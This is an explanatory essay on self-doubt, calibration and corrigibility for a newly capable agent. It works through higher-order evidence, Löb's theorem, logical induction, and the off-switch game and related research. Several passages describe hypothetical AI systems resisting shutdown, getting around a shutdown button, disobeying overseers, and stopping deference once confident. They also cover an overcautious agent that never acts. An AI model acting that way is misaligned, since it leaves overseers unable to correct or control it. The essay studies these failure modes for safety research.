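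Rules can be wrong too. Yudkowsky imagines beings that greatly overestimate the harm they do to others and would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. They would need a rule telling them to act despite their estimates. An agent therefore needs to know which way its judgment is biased to choose a rule, and a newly capable agent may not know. It can still compare which mistake would be worse. In the example of the drastic act, following the rule means giving up at most 10 in gains to avoid losses of up to 19,800.

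A rule protects the agent only if the agent doesn't decide when to make exceptions. Yudkowsky rejects the wording "when it seems like it would benefit the tribe", because someone convinced of their own case will answer that it really would. If the agent may set the prohibition aside whenever it feels sure, it will do so for most of the 99 harmful acts it approved, since it feels sure about them.

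## Whether an agent can trust its own correction of its estimates

An operator that suspects its estimate of 0.98 is too high can lower it, but it has to use its own judgment to decide by how much. The fault that inflated the estimate may also affect the correction. For example, the operator that dismisses most of its failures as bad luck would consult its record and lower its estimate only to 0.957. The correction is honest and in the right direction but too small, because the habit that made the operator overconfident also kept failures out of its record.

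Language models have a similar problem. The copies that Kaddour and colleagues asked to review a model's work were themselves overconfident.

### A pilot who may be short of oxygen

Philosophers discuss this problem as one of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* opens with a standard example, based on cases by Adam Elga, David Christensen and others. A pilot in an unpressurised aircraft calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves the person feeling clear-headed. In the example, pilots making such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

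Her calculation is correct, and it looks correct when she goes through it again. That tells her little, since a hypoxic pilot would find a faulty calculation just as convincing. She also can't argue that she must be thinking clearly because the gauges show enough fuel and she concluded that they do, since that argument relies on the reasoning she has cause to doubt. Many philosophers hold that she should set that reasoning aside and judge her reliability on independent grounds, such as the altitude.

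Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts this kind of evidence with an updated weather forecast, which may give someone a reason to expect less sun tomorrow without suggesting that they reasoned badly before. The altimeter reading suggests that the pilot reasoned badly, but it has no direct bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. It is also evidence only about the pilot, so a colleague on the ground who made the same calculation from the same readings would have no reason to doubt the result.

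The pilot may be able to use her own earlier judgment. *Bayesianism and self-doubt* discusses a person who was unimpaired on Sunday but might be drugged on Monday, and points out that if she trusts her memory, she can defer to her Sunday judgment about what the evidence supports. The pilot could likewise work out before take-off which gauge readings would be enough for the trip. This helps a newly capable agent less, because its earlier self had no experience of the new ability either. But the operator can at least decide what will count as a failure before any occur, which makes failures harder to excuse later.

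### Roush's rule for self-doubt

Roush, in *Second Guessing*, proposes a rule for how far an agent should revise its confidence. The agent should move it to the success rate that it believes holds for judgments made with that confidence. In symbols,

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.

P is the agent's degree of belief, PR is objective probability, and q here is the proposition that a repair will succeed. Suppose the agent believes q to degree x, and q has an objective probability of y whenever the agent believes it to that degree. Then the agent should believe q to degree y.

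Suppose the operator has been right 90% of the time when its confidence was 0.98. The rule lowers its confidence in the next repair from 0.98 to 0.90, which changes the expected value from +0.58 to −1.10, so the operator abstains. The arithmetic is the same as in statistical recalibration, but Roush also explains why a rational agent should accept the result. The rule can raise confidence too. An operator that has been right 98% of the time when its confidence was 0.94 should go ahead with repairs it would otherwise have declined.

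Roush derives the rule from the Principal Principle, according to which one's confidence in a proposition should equal what one takes its objective probability to be. The operator believes that it is 98% confident in this repair, and that repairs in which it is 98% confident have a 90% chance of success. It needs an extra assumption to infer that this repair has a 90% chance, and so that its confidence should be 90%. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, avoids that assumption by starting from a conditional version of the principle.

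Roush accepts only a limited form of the rule's main rival, the idea that an agent should always stand by its current confidence. She agrees that merely noticing one's confidence is no reason to change one's mind, but argues that learning how often such confidence is justified does provide a reason. Her example is a witness to a murder who is 95% sure of the killer's identity and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Cross-examination can provide similar evidence from outside, and DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) study how theories of higher-order evidence apply to it.

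An agent may not be able to doubt itself coherently in this way. If the operator gives a repair a 98% chance of success, it must give failure a 2% chance, so it can't give a 10% chance to the statement "I am 98% confident and the repair will fail". Elga and Andy Egan showed more generally that people who know their own beliefs well can't coherently regard themselves as very bad judges of the matter in question. On their view, such people should revise the belief and avoid thinking of themselves as bad judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* objects that this removes the reason for revising, since a person has to admit a fault to correct it.

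In Roush's framework, the operator's doubt is about the objective probability of success. An operator that is 98% confident of success but believes the objective probability is 90% violates the Principal Principle. It violates the laws of probability only if it is completely certain of both its own confidence and its reliability. The operator can therefore hold the doubt coherently and then use the rule to resolve it.

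The rule uses the success rate that the agent believes it has, which may differ from its true rate. Roush expects the rule to help only when the agent's beliefs about its own reliability are sound. The operator that leaves failures out of its record still follows the rule perfectly when it moves its estimate to 0.957.

### Correcting without a good record

A newly capable agent may never have made a judgment at 0.98 whose outcome it knows. Even an experienced agent couldn't collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain how its success rate varies with its confidence. To deal with this, Roush extended the rule to uncertain evidence. An agent with confidence x gives weight w to the possibility that x is right, and the remaining weight to the possibility that it is off:

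new confidence = w·x + (1 − w)·z,

where z is the average probability of success if x is off.

In her version of the pilot case, the pilot is at first 99% sure that she has enough fuel, and half of the people at her altitude have hypoxia. If she has no idea in which direction or how far she might be wrong, she can set z at 0.5. Her new confidence is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745.

In the encyclopedia's version, the probability would fall to 0.5 because half of all the pilots' answers are wrong. If the chance of being off were 70%, it would fall to about 0.65. Even at 0.745, she shouldn't rely on the fuel if running out would do at least three times as much harm as arriving would do good, because the action threshold would then be at least 0.75.

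The operator could set z at 0.90, the success rate of newcomers at other plants. It would then have to be more than about 65% sure that its own figure of 0.98 is right before going ahead. If it set z at 0.5, as the pilot did, it would have to be more than 94% sure.

This only partly answers the objection. The agent can now use the rule without a record of its own, but it has to choose w and z with the judgment it has reason to doubt. It can rely less on that judgment by basing both values on other agents' results, for example by finding out how many newcomers who felt sure of success succeeded.

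Philosophers also disagree about what an agent should do when it has no independent evidence about its reliability. One requirement is that the agent lower its confidence unless it has good independent reason to trust its estimate. A looser one is that it do so only if it has good independent reason to think the estimate mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen and Katia Vavova argue that the stricter requirement leads to general scepticism, while the looser one doesn't. But the looser one would leave an estimate of 0.98 unchanged in an agent that nobody had ever tested. The operator has to lower its estimate under either requirement, because the newcomers' record is an independent reason for doubt. The first operator to attempt a live repair would have no such record, so the choice between the requirements would matter much more.

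The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* mentions another difficulty, which the statistician Philip Dawid found in 1982. A forecaster with fully coherent probabilities is already certain that it will be calibrated in the long run, so it has to regard any finite run of misses as bad luck. It therefore must not revise its probabilities on the grounds that its track record shows signs of miscalibration, however strong those signs are. Roush's framework avoids this result by using higher-order probability to represent judgments about the track record.

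### Where the doubting stops

After lowering its confidence from 0.98 to 0.90, the operator could ask how often the judgments it makes with 0.90 confidence turn out to be true. The answer might lead to another correction, and then another, so that it never settles on an estimate. According to research Roush cites, people who chronically doubt their judgment tend to be indecisive and to procrastinate, although they don't differ from others on measures of intelligence.

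Roush replies that each correction needs new evidence. To correct its estimate a second time, the operator needs the success rate of repairs that it first rated 0.98 and then lowered to 0.90, rather than the success rate for all its past judgments at 0.90. A third correction would need a still narrower group. The evidence soon runs out, perhaps often after a single correction, and the agent should then stop. An operator that has just corrected itself for the first time has no past repairs that it lowered from 0.98 to 0.90, so it stays at 0.90.

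This gives the agent a principled place to stop, but running out of evidence doesn't show that the last estimate is right. The operator that stopped at 0.957 could repeat its correction indefinitely without discovering the missing failures. It needs a different kind of evidence, such as a colleague's count of the same attempts.

### If the first answer was right

The pilot calculated correctly, so her gauges and maps do support the conclusion that she has enough fuel. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) argues in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* that it may be rational for someone in this position to keep the original belief, even with what looks like strong evidence that the belief is irrational.

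She argues that the alternative leads to conflicting rules. One correct rule requires the pilot to believe what her instruments support, and another requires her to give up that belief when she has evidence that her thinking is impaired. Adding an exception for impairment to the first rule only postpones the conflict, because the pilot could also get evidence that she had misapplied the amended rule. Ranking the two rules requires a further rule, and she could get evidence against that one too. The series must either continue forever or end in a rule that no evidence can defeat. But if some rule can be immune to self-doubt, it is hard to see why the original one couldn't have been.

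Critics reply that keeping the belief has strange consequences. The pilot would think, "I have enough fuel, but my evidence probably doesn't support that." If she made many such calculations and treated each conclusion as true, she could count them all as successes and infer that altitude has never affected her. The philosopher Sophie Horowitz uses this kind of reasoning to argue against separating a belief from one's view of whether the evidence supports it.

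Suppose 100 pilots have each concluded that they have enough fuel, and 50 are right. Arriving is worth +1, and running out of fuel is worth −20. If they all continue, the total is 50 − 1,000 = −950, compared with 0 if they all turn back. Continuing only when the calculation is correct would give +50, but the pilots can't follow that rule, because those who are wrong feel just as sure as those who are right.

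The pilots' accuracy also improves on average if they lower their confidence from 0.99 to 0.5. At 0.99, a pilot who is right has a Brier penalty of 0.0001 and one who is wrong has a penalty of 0.9801, for an average of about 0.49. At 0.5, every pilot has a penalty of 0.25. The 50 who were right become less accurate, which is partly why higher-order evidence is puzzling. An ideal reasoner can expect such evidence to lead her away from the truth, but a pilot who may be hypoxic has no grounds for assuming that she is reasoning ideally.

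Some philosophers have tried to give more credit to the person who reasoned well. In an example by Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton reasons correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If they matched their confidence to their reliability, each would be 60% confident in their own conclusion. Sliwa and Horowitz propose instead that both should be 60% confident in the conclusion the evidence supports. Ana can't follow that advice because she doesn't know which conclusion that is, a problem noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

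Lasonen-Aarnio concedes that people who ignore evidence of their own impairment are unreasonable and show dispositions that are bad for gaining knowledge or true beliefs. The remaining dispute is whether their original belief can still be rational. Christensen thinks the most rational response to such evidence can violate some ideal of reasoning. González de Prado, in *Dispossessing Defeat*, argues that a person who becomes cautious because of misleading self-doubt has not failed to respond properly to their reasons. For an agent deciding whether to take a risky action, Lasonen-Aarnio's concession is enough to justify caution.

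### The case against modest epistemology

Modest epistemology is the view that people should set aside claims to special insight and give their own reasoning little more weight than that of others in a similar position. It draws some support from Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs can't disagree if each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. If two people hear each other out and still disagree, at least one has probably made a mistake, and neither can simply assume it was the other.

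Critics of this view object that an agent can get so occupied with discounting its own estimates that it neglects the question itself. For example, an operator might spend the afternoon adjusting its estimate for overconfidence instead of examining the valve. The critics recommend that an agent spend most of its time on the question, less on its own reliability, and very little on how well it judges that reliability. The plant example supports their point, since the operator gained more from learning the warning signs of a bad repair than from recalibration alone.

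They also object that modesty ignores evidence. A modest person estimates their own reliability from how often people are right when they think their methods are good, without considering what those methods are. Taken literally, this would require someone who is wide awake to assign a probability of about one in three to being asleep, because dreamers often think they are awake too. The first AI to become more intelligent than any person would have to conclude that it was probably a psychiatric patient, like others who had believed the same about themselves.

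Suppose 100 new operators each estimate their competence at 0.98 but succeed at 90% of repairs overall. Twenty of them rehearsed under unstable conditions and succeed at 98% of repairs, while the other 80 succeed at 88%. If one of the 20 rates itself at the 90% average for the whole group, it will abstain and give up an expected gain of 0.58 per repair.

Modesty doesn't have to ignore such differences, as long as the agent is careful about which ones it counts. A rehearsal log distinguishes the 20 operators from the other 80, but a feeling of having prepared unusually well doesn't if nearly all 100 have it. The agent should ask whether the evidence that sets it apart would look different to it if the agent were wrong. People who are awake can often pass this test, because waking life differs from dreams in ways they can notice. The pilot can't pass it by checking whether her mind feels clear,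 because hypoxia leaves that feeling intact. A newly capable agent often can't pass it either, because it hasn't yet learned what its mistakes look like.

Defenders of modesty also cite forecasting tournaments, in which careful combinations of many people's forecasts beat almost every individual. But some forecasters do better than the average participant year after year, so giving everyone equal weight would waste information. These results support weighting opinions by track record, but an agent without a record can't use that method to decide how much weight to give its own opinion.

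An agent can also think for itself and then discount its conclusion. The operator can examine the valve, form its own estimate, and only then combine it with the newcomers' success rate. The critics do something similar when they defer to particular people whose judgment has proved better than they expected. Their objection about wasted attention still stands, but it applies to the time spent on self-correction, not to making any correction.

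### What a system can prove about itself

Formal logic contains a stricter version of the problem. Consider an AI system that takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe. The system might want to approve in advance any action that its later self will prove safe by the same method. It would then need to prove, for every relevant statement φ, that

if T proves φ, then φ is true.

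The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal system T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that T can prove. The theorem applies when a computer program can list T's axioms and those axioms include enough arithmetic to describe proofs from T. If such a system proved this conditional for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones.

Löb's proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves ψ, then φ". If T proves ψ, then T also proves that ψ has a proof, and so T proves φ. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ". Suppose T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together, these two statements imply "if T proves ψ, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ, and therefore also proves φ.

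In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle. A system with stronger axioms can prove that T is sound, but it can't prove its own soundness. An agent that insists on this kind of proof can therefore approve a successor only if its axioms are weaker than the agent's own. If each successor builds another this way, the axioms weaken at every step.

The theorem rules out a system's proof of its own soundness, but it doesn't show that the system's reasoning is unsound. Such a proof would have been worth little on its own, because an inconsistent set of axioms proves every statement, including the statement that it is sound. The operator needs only a probability of success above 0.952, which it can support with evidence from trials.

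### Self-trust in logical induction

Agents that reason with probabilities can have a weaker kind of self-trust. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved, and revises them day by day as proofs come in. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices while risking only a limited loss.

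This condition leads to a form of calibration. Suppose the algorithm keeps pricing statements at $0.98, but only 90% of them are true. A trader who sells one share of each would gain $0.08 per share on average. If the mispricing continued forever, the trader would make unlimited profits, so a logical inductor must eventually correct it. The formal result covers an efficiently generated sequence of statements that the axioms can prove or disprove. If infinitely many of these statements receive prices in a given range, and the proportion of those statements that are true approaches a limit, that limit lies within the range. If the proportion has no limit, it still comes arbitrarily close to the range again and again.

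A logical inductor also comes to treat its later probabilities as reliable without proving that they are. Conditional on its later probability for a statement being above p, its present probability for that statement is at least about p, and the error in this approximation shrinks to zero over time. If its axioms are consistent, the inductor also becomes confident that they produce no contradiction in proofs up to any length it can compute in advance. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the inductor assigns high probabilities and doesn't prove its own soundness.

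These properties hold in the limit, so they do not guarantee that a new agent's next judgment is reliable. The definition of a logical inductor forbids unlimited trading profits but allows limited ones. If an algorithm priced its first 1,000 statements at $0.98 each and only 900 were true, a trader who sold one share of each would make $80, and the algorithm could still be a logical inductor. Changing its prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether it meets the definition.

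The theorems also assume that proofs keep arriving whatever the inductor does. An operator that declines a repair never finds out whether the repair would have worked, so a mistaken estimate may go uncorrected for as long as the operator abstains. If it acts, the theorems put no limit on how long the correction will take. The operator could lose an average of 1.10 per repair over its first thousand live repairs and still be perfectly calibrated in the limit.

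## Choosing between acting, testing, asking and abstaining

An operator that can't fully trust its estimate still has to decide whether to repair the next fault, rehearse the repair first, ask someone else to decide, or leave the fault alone.

### The four options in one case

Suppose the operator knows that it is either good at live repairs, with a competence of 0.99, or poor at them, with a competence of 0.80. The gain is 1 and the harm is 20, as before. A repair is then worth 0.99 − 0.20 = +0.79 if the operator is good and 0.80 − 4.00 = −3.20 if it is poor. If the operator is 70% sure that it is good, acting at once has an expected value of

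0.7 × 0.79 − 0.3 × 3.20 = −0.41.

Abstaining is worth 0, so it is better than acting at once. The operator would need to be about 80% sure for acting at once to be worthwhile.

Now suppose it can make ten free trials on the rig, under realistic conditions, and will act only if all ten succeed. A good operator has a 90.4% chance of this and a poor one has a 10.7% chance, so the plan is worth

0.7 × 0.904 × 0.79 − 0.3 × 0.107 × 3.20 = +0.40.

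The value of information is how much the expected value of a decision rises when the agent can learn something before deciding. Here it is 0.40, because the operator's expected value is 0.40 with the trials, and without them it would abstain and get 0. Finding out for certain whether it is good would gain the operator 0.55, so no test could be worth more than that.

It could also ask an overseer who judges whether the operator is good, and who is wrong 20% of the time in either direction. The overseer approves 80% of good operators and 20% of poor ones, so asking is worth

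0.7 × 0.8 × 0.79 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 3.20 = +0.25.

The table compares this operator with one that is 95% sure it is good.

| Option | Value if 70% sure | Value if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −0.41 | +0.59 |
| Make ten free trials, then decide | +0.40 | +0.69 |
| Ask an overseer who errs 20% of the time | +0.25 | +0.57 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

### Why overconfident agents test too little

To the operator that is 95% sure, running the ten trials is worth only about 0.10 more than acting at once. This assumes it would still act after one failure in ten, which is the right choice at that confidence. If it acted only after ten successes, the trials would be worth 0.07. At 99.9% confidence, they would be worth about 0.001, because the operator would be almost certain that the results would not change its decision.

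Overconfidence therefore lowers the value an agent sees in testing, as well as raising the value it sees in acting. Suppose 70 of every 100 operators with the same evidence are good, so the right confidence is 70%, but the operator is 95% sure that it is good. If running the trials means losing 0.20 in production, it will skip them and act, for a true expected value of −0.41. A calibrated operator would run the trials, for an expected value of 0.20. If the trials involved no lost production, the overconfident operator would run them too, but it would act even after one failure, so its expected value would be 0.19 instead of 0.40.

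An operator that starts out 70% confident in its ability and completes ten trials without error ends up about 95% confident, so one that starts at 95% without any trials is assuming evidence it doesn't have.

Too little confidence can also make testing look pointless. Suppose an operator gives itself only a 20% chance of being good. Ten clean trials would raise that to 68%, still short of the 80% it needs to act, so it sees no value in running them. A longer series could raise it to 80%, but the operator may never start one.

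When running a test reduces the payoff, the operator needs two cut-offs for its confidence, as in Pauker and Kassirer's analysis of medical tests. If the ten trials reduce the payoff by 0.20, the operator should abstain when it is less than about 51% sure that it is good, test when it is between 51% and 91% sure, and act without testing when it is more than 91% sure.

### Smaller steps and reversible ones

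An agent can't practise some abilities without risk, but it can often begin where the stakes are low. Suppose the plant has a minor line where a successful live repair gains 0.1 and a failed one loses 2. The threshold is the same as before, so at 70% confidence the agent would lose an average of 0.041 per repair, or 0.41 over a fixed series of ten.

The operator can do better by stopping at the first failure. A good operator would then attempt 9.6 of the ten small repairs on average, and a poor one 4.5. The series is now worth +0.10, because good operators attempt most of the repairs. If all ten succeed, the operator can go on to the full-size repair, which adds 0.40, as it did after the free trials. The whole plan is worth 0.50, more than rehearsing on the rig, because the small repairs are useful in themselves.

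Staging fails if small repairs don't share the features that make large ones go wrong. It also fails if a mistake on the minor line can do as much harm as one on the major line, for example because both lines share a pressure vessel.

Making an action reversible is another way to lower the stakes. If the operator fits a bypass that lets it undo half of its failed repairs before they do any damage, the average harm of a failure drops from 20 to 10. At 70% confidence, the operator's average competence is 0.933, so acting at once is now worth 0.933 − 0.67 = +0.26, even though the operator is no better at repairs than before.

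An irreversible action ends the agent's chance to choose differently after learning more, and the simple formula doesn't include that loss. Suppose an examination next week will show for certain whether the operator is good, and that waiting reduces the expected value by 0.10. For the operator that is 95% sure, acting today is worth 0.59. Waiting, and then acting only if it passes, is worth 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. It should therefore leave the fault alone this week, even though a repair has a positive expected value. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Waiting has no option value if the agent won't learn anything in the meantime.

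### The cost of always abstaining

Abstaining produces no evidence about an operator's competence, so after a year of it, a good operator and a poor one have the same record, and the argument for abstaining is as strong as it was on the first day.

Suppose the operator is 70% sure that it is good, has no rig or minor line, and expects a series of full-size faults. Each repair considered alone is worth −0.41, so an operator that considers one fault at a time will never act. It could instead make real repairs until its first failure and then stop for good. This policy is worth −0.04 with seven faults ahead, +0.28 with eight, +1.00 with ten, and about +30 with a hundred. Abstaining is therefore right when the operator faces a single fault, but always abstaining is a mistake when it expects eight or more.

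The calculation doesn't justify every experiment, because it assumes that a failure causes harm of at most 20. If the first failure destroyed the plant, there would be no later repairs in which to use what the operator had learned. The calculation also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. If the plant keeps the gains while its neighbours suffer the failures, the neighbours have reason to insist on rehearsals.

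### The off-switch game

Asking, unlike testing, lets another party make the decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has reason to allow this. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action that would have value U to a human. The robot wants to do what is best for the human but is unsure of U. It can act without consulting the human, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off.

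A human who knows U and chooses rationally will allow the action only when U is positive. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with its next best option, is then the smaller of two quantities:

P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0].

The first is what the robot gains over switching itself off, and the second is the loss it avoids by not taking harmful actions. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever U could be positive or negative.

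In the plant, a perfect overseer lets the operator learn for certain whether the action is good, and this is worth the smaller of the two values the operator compares. The operator that is 70% sure compares 0.55 with 0.96, so the overseer is worth 0.55 to it. For the operator that is 95% sure, the values are 0.75 and 0.16, so the same overseer is worth 0.16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their result is exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has negative expected value.

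The result assumes that the robot shares the human's interests and that the human's decision depends on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting. The result also assumes that the game has only one round, that asking carries no penalty, and that the human is the robot's only source of further information.

Real overseers make mistakes. The authors' example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. When the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², they show that its incentive to wait is

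σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′ is its slope, or how strongly the human's decision responds to that value. A correction is a human decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows as the robot becomes more uncertain and as the human's judgment improves. The second is the loss the robot would expect if corrections were unrelated to U.

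The plant shows the same trade-off. At 70% confidence, the operator should ask any overseer who errs less than about 37% of the time. At 95%, the limit falls to about 18%, so an overseer who errs 20% of the time is no longer worth asking. Bypassing this overseer gains about 0.02 per repair if 95% confidence is justified, but loses 0.66 if the right figure was 70%, from +0.25 to −0.41.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their simulations, a robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Excess uncertainty caused a larger loss when the robot had more actions to choose from.

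### How obedient an agent should be

An agent that receives orders can follow them or act on its own estimate of what the person wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared robots that always obey with robots that infer a person's preferences from the orders and then do what seems best. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of the person is correct, the best inferring robot does better than the obedient one, but only by sometimes disobeying.

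The robot's model may be wrong, though. In the simulations, each action had ten features that could matter to the person. A robot unaware of some of them disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot that considered extra, irrelevant features erred toward obeying too much, but still did better than one that always obeyed. An agent that has overlooked something therefore tends to be too independent, which is a particular danger when the ability is new.

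Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys its first few orders even when it disagrees, and checks how often its own model would have led to the same action. If the match is poor, it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, a robot whose model lacked some features did better than it had without the trial, and a robot with a complete model did no worse in the long run. The operator could do the same by following the overseer's decisions on its first ten repairs and recording what it would have done itself.

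### When the agent is wrong about the stakes

Willingness to accept correction or shutdown is part of what AI researchers call corrigibility. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) summarises an earlier proposal by Soares and colleagues for how a corrigible system should behave. The system should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, but no incentive to press the button itself or to prevent anyone from pressing it. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In this framework, a robot learns a person's goals by interacting with them.

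Carey objects that a robot can be uncertain about the person's goals and still be certain of something false. In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the robot values the bad outcome at +54. A robot with this error prefers the risky action whatever the person says. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5, more than the gains in the other cases can make up.

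A shutdown button helps only if the robot is forced to obey it. Otherwise, the faulty robot compares 0 for shutting down with the large reward it imagines for continuing, and it continues. With forced obedience, the person can order the safe action, shut the robot down if it disobeys, and expect 0.9. But a faulty robot will get around the button if it can find a way. If the designers reward shutdown heavily, even a sound robot will get itself shut down. If they make shutdown exactly as attractive as continuing, the robot will avoid the button for even a trivial benefit.

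The operator could make a less dramatic mistake with a similar effect. Suppose it is only 70% sure that it is good, but misreads the harm from a failure as 2 instead of 20. It then values a repair at +0.97 if it is good and +0.40 if it is poor. Both values are positive, so neither a test nor an overseer could change its mind, and it sees no value in either. If an overseer says no, the operator will think the overseer is mistaken. An agent that is unsure of its competence will be led to ask only if it also estimates the stakes roughly correctly.

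Carey also found a gap in the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed. A robot's model might treat a good action and a bad one as the same. By its own measure, the robot would predict every order perfectly, so it would pass the trial and then take the bad action every time. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks this is feasible but leaves open how to do it.

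*The Off-Switch Game* and its critics agree on much of the mathematics but disagree about how much a designer can safely assume. The assumptions can be demanding. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions for a CIRL agent to shut down when it should, including that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the person has observed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two approaches that don't rely on the agent's uncertainty about its goal. Designers can try to make the agent indifferent to shutdown, or they can build it to behave as if shutdown will never happen, so that it has no reason to guard against it.

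### Deference that ends with learning

Even an agent with no programming error may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute about this between MIRI (Yudkowsky's organisation) and CHAI (the Berkeley research centre led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper). MIRI calls its objection the problem of fully updated deference.

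Suppose an AI thinks people want one of two outcomes, each equally likely. It can bring about either one perfectly. The outcome is worth 1 if it is the one people want and 0 if it isn't. People left to themselves would achieve 0.8. If the AI had to choose now, it would expect 0.5, so it would prefer to be shut down and let people proceed. But if it can stay on, watch people until it knows which outcome they want, and then act, it expects 1. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now, before it has learned anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem, writing that a robot with other sources of information may disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

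Resistance to shutdown might be harmless if people wanted one of the two things the AI considers possible. If they want some third thing, the AI will still become certain of one of the two and interpret their protests as mistakes. Its designers could try to make it believe it can't learn from watching people, but then it would have no reason to treat a shutdown request as informative either. If nothing could ever resolve its uncertainty, it would act on the average of the possibilities, as though it had a fixed goal.

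Defenders of the CIRL approach reply that an agent should stop deferring to people at some point. They argue that a good reasoner who learns what people want, including how they err, will eventually act at least as well on its own as it would with their corrections. In their view, an agent required to defer permanently could never draw this obvious conclusion.

The operator's case supports both ending deference and continuing it. At 70% confidence that it is good at the task, the operator should ask the overseer. After ten clean trials it is about 95% confident and should stop asking, provided it really is either good or poor. But there is a third possibility, that it is good in steady conditions and poor in unstable ones. Clean trials in steady conditions would then lead it to stop asking while it was still unsafe in unstable ones. Whether an agent should stop deferring depends on whether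 the possibilities it considers include the true one, and a newly capable agent has the least reason to be confident that they do.

The more ambitious aim is an agent that allows for mistakes it can't list. *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry in Arbital's online reference on AI alignment, describes an agent that thinks about itself as its programmers do. It would regard its own design as incomplete and possibly mistaken, welcome correction, and ask before taking large or strange new actions. It would also be suspicious if it calculated that an action had enormous value.

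Researchers have not settled how to build such an agent, and simply maximising expected reward won't produce one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a formal no-go result for agents that do this. In its setting, the agent gets zero reward from the moment it shuts down, tampering with the reward yields more than twice the best ordinary reward, and some outcomes that people regard as catastrophic yield a positive reward.

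### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes another way for an agent to handle unlisted dangers. The agent keeps many models of how the world might work, each with a probability. At every step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then finds each plan's worst expected result among those models and picks the plan whose worst result is best.

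The agent can also let a mentor choose its next action. To decide, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

In a simplified version of the plant, the operator has two models, one in which it is good at repairs and one in which it is poor. With β at 0.95, an operator that is 70% sure it is good must consider both. The worst case for a live repair is −3.20, so the operator asks or abstains. It acts alone only when it is more than 95% sure, a level it just reaches after ten clean trials. An operator that maximised expected value would act at 80%. Between 80% and 95%, the pessimistic operator gives up a gain of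 up to 0.59 per repair but is protected if its confidence is too high.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event in a broad class, the chance that the agent never causes it for the first time without the mentor is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the initial probability of the true model of the world, and c is a comparison of w with the probability of a second model, which matches the truth until the event happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. No observation before the event can count against the second model. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering that model and so avoids the event. The designers don't need to name the event or recognise it as dangerous.

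The protection can require extreme caution. If w were 0.01 and c were 0.001, a 99% guarantee would need a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor act for a period first to raise the probability of the true model. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking falls toward zero. But they give no limit on how long this takes, and computing the agent's choices exactly is impractical unless the set of models is very simple.

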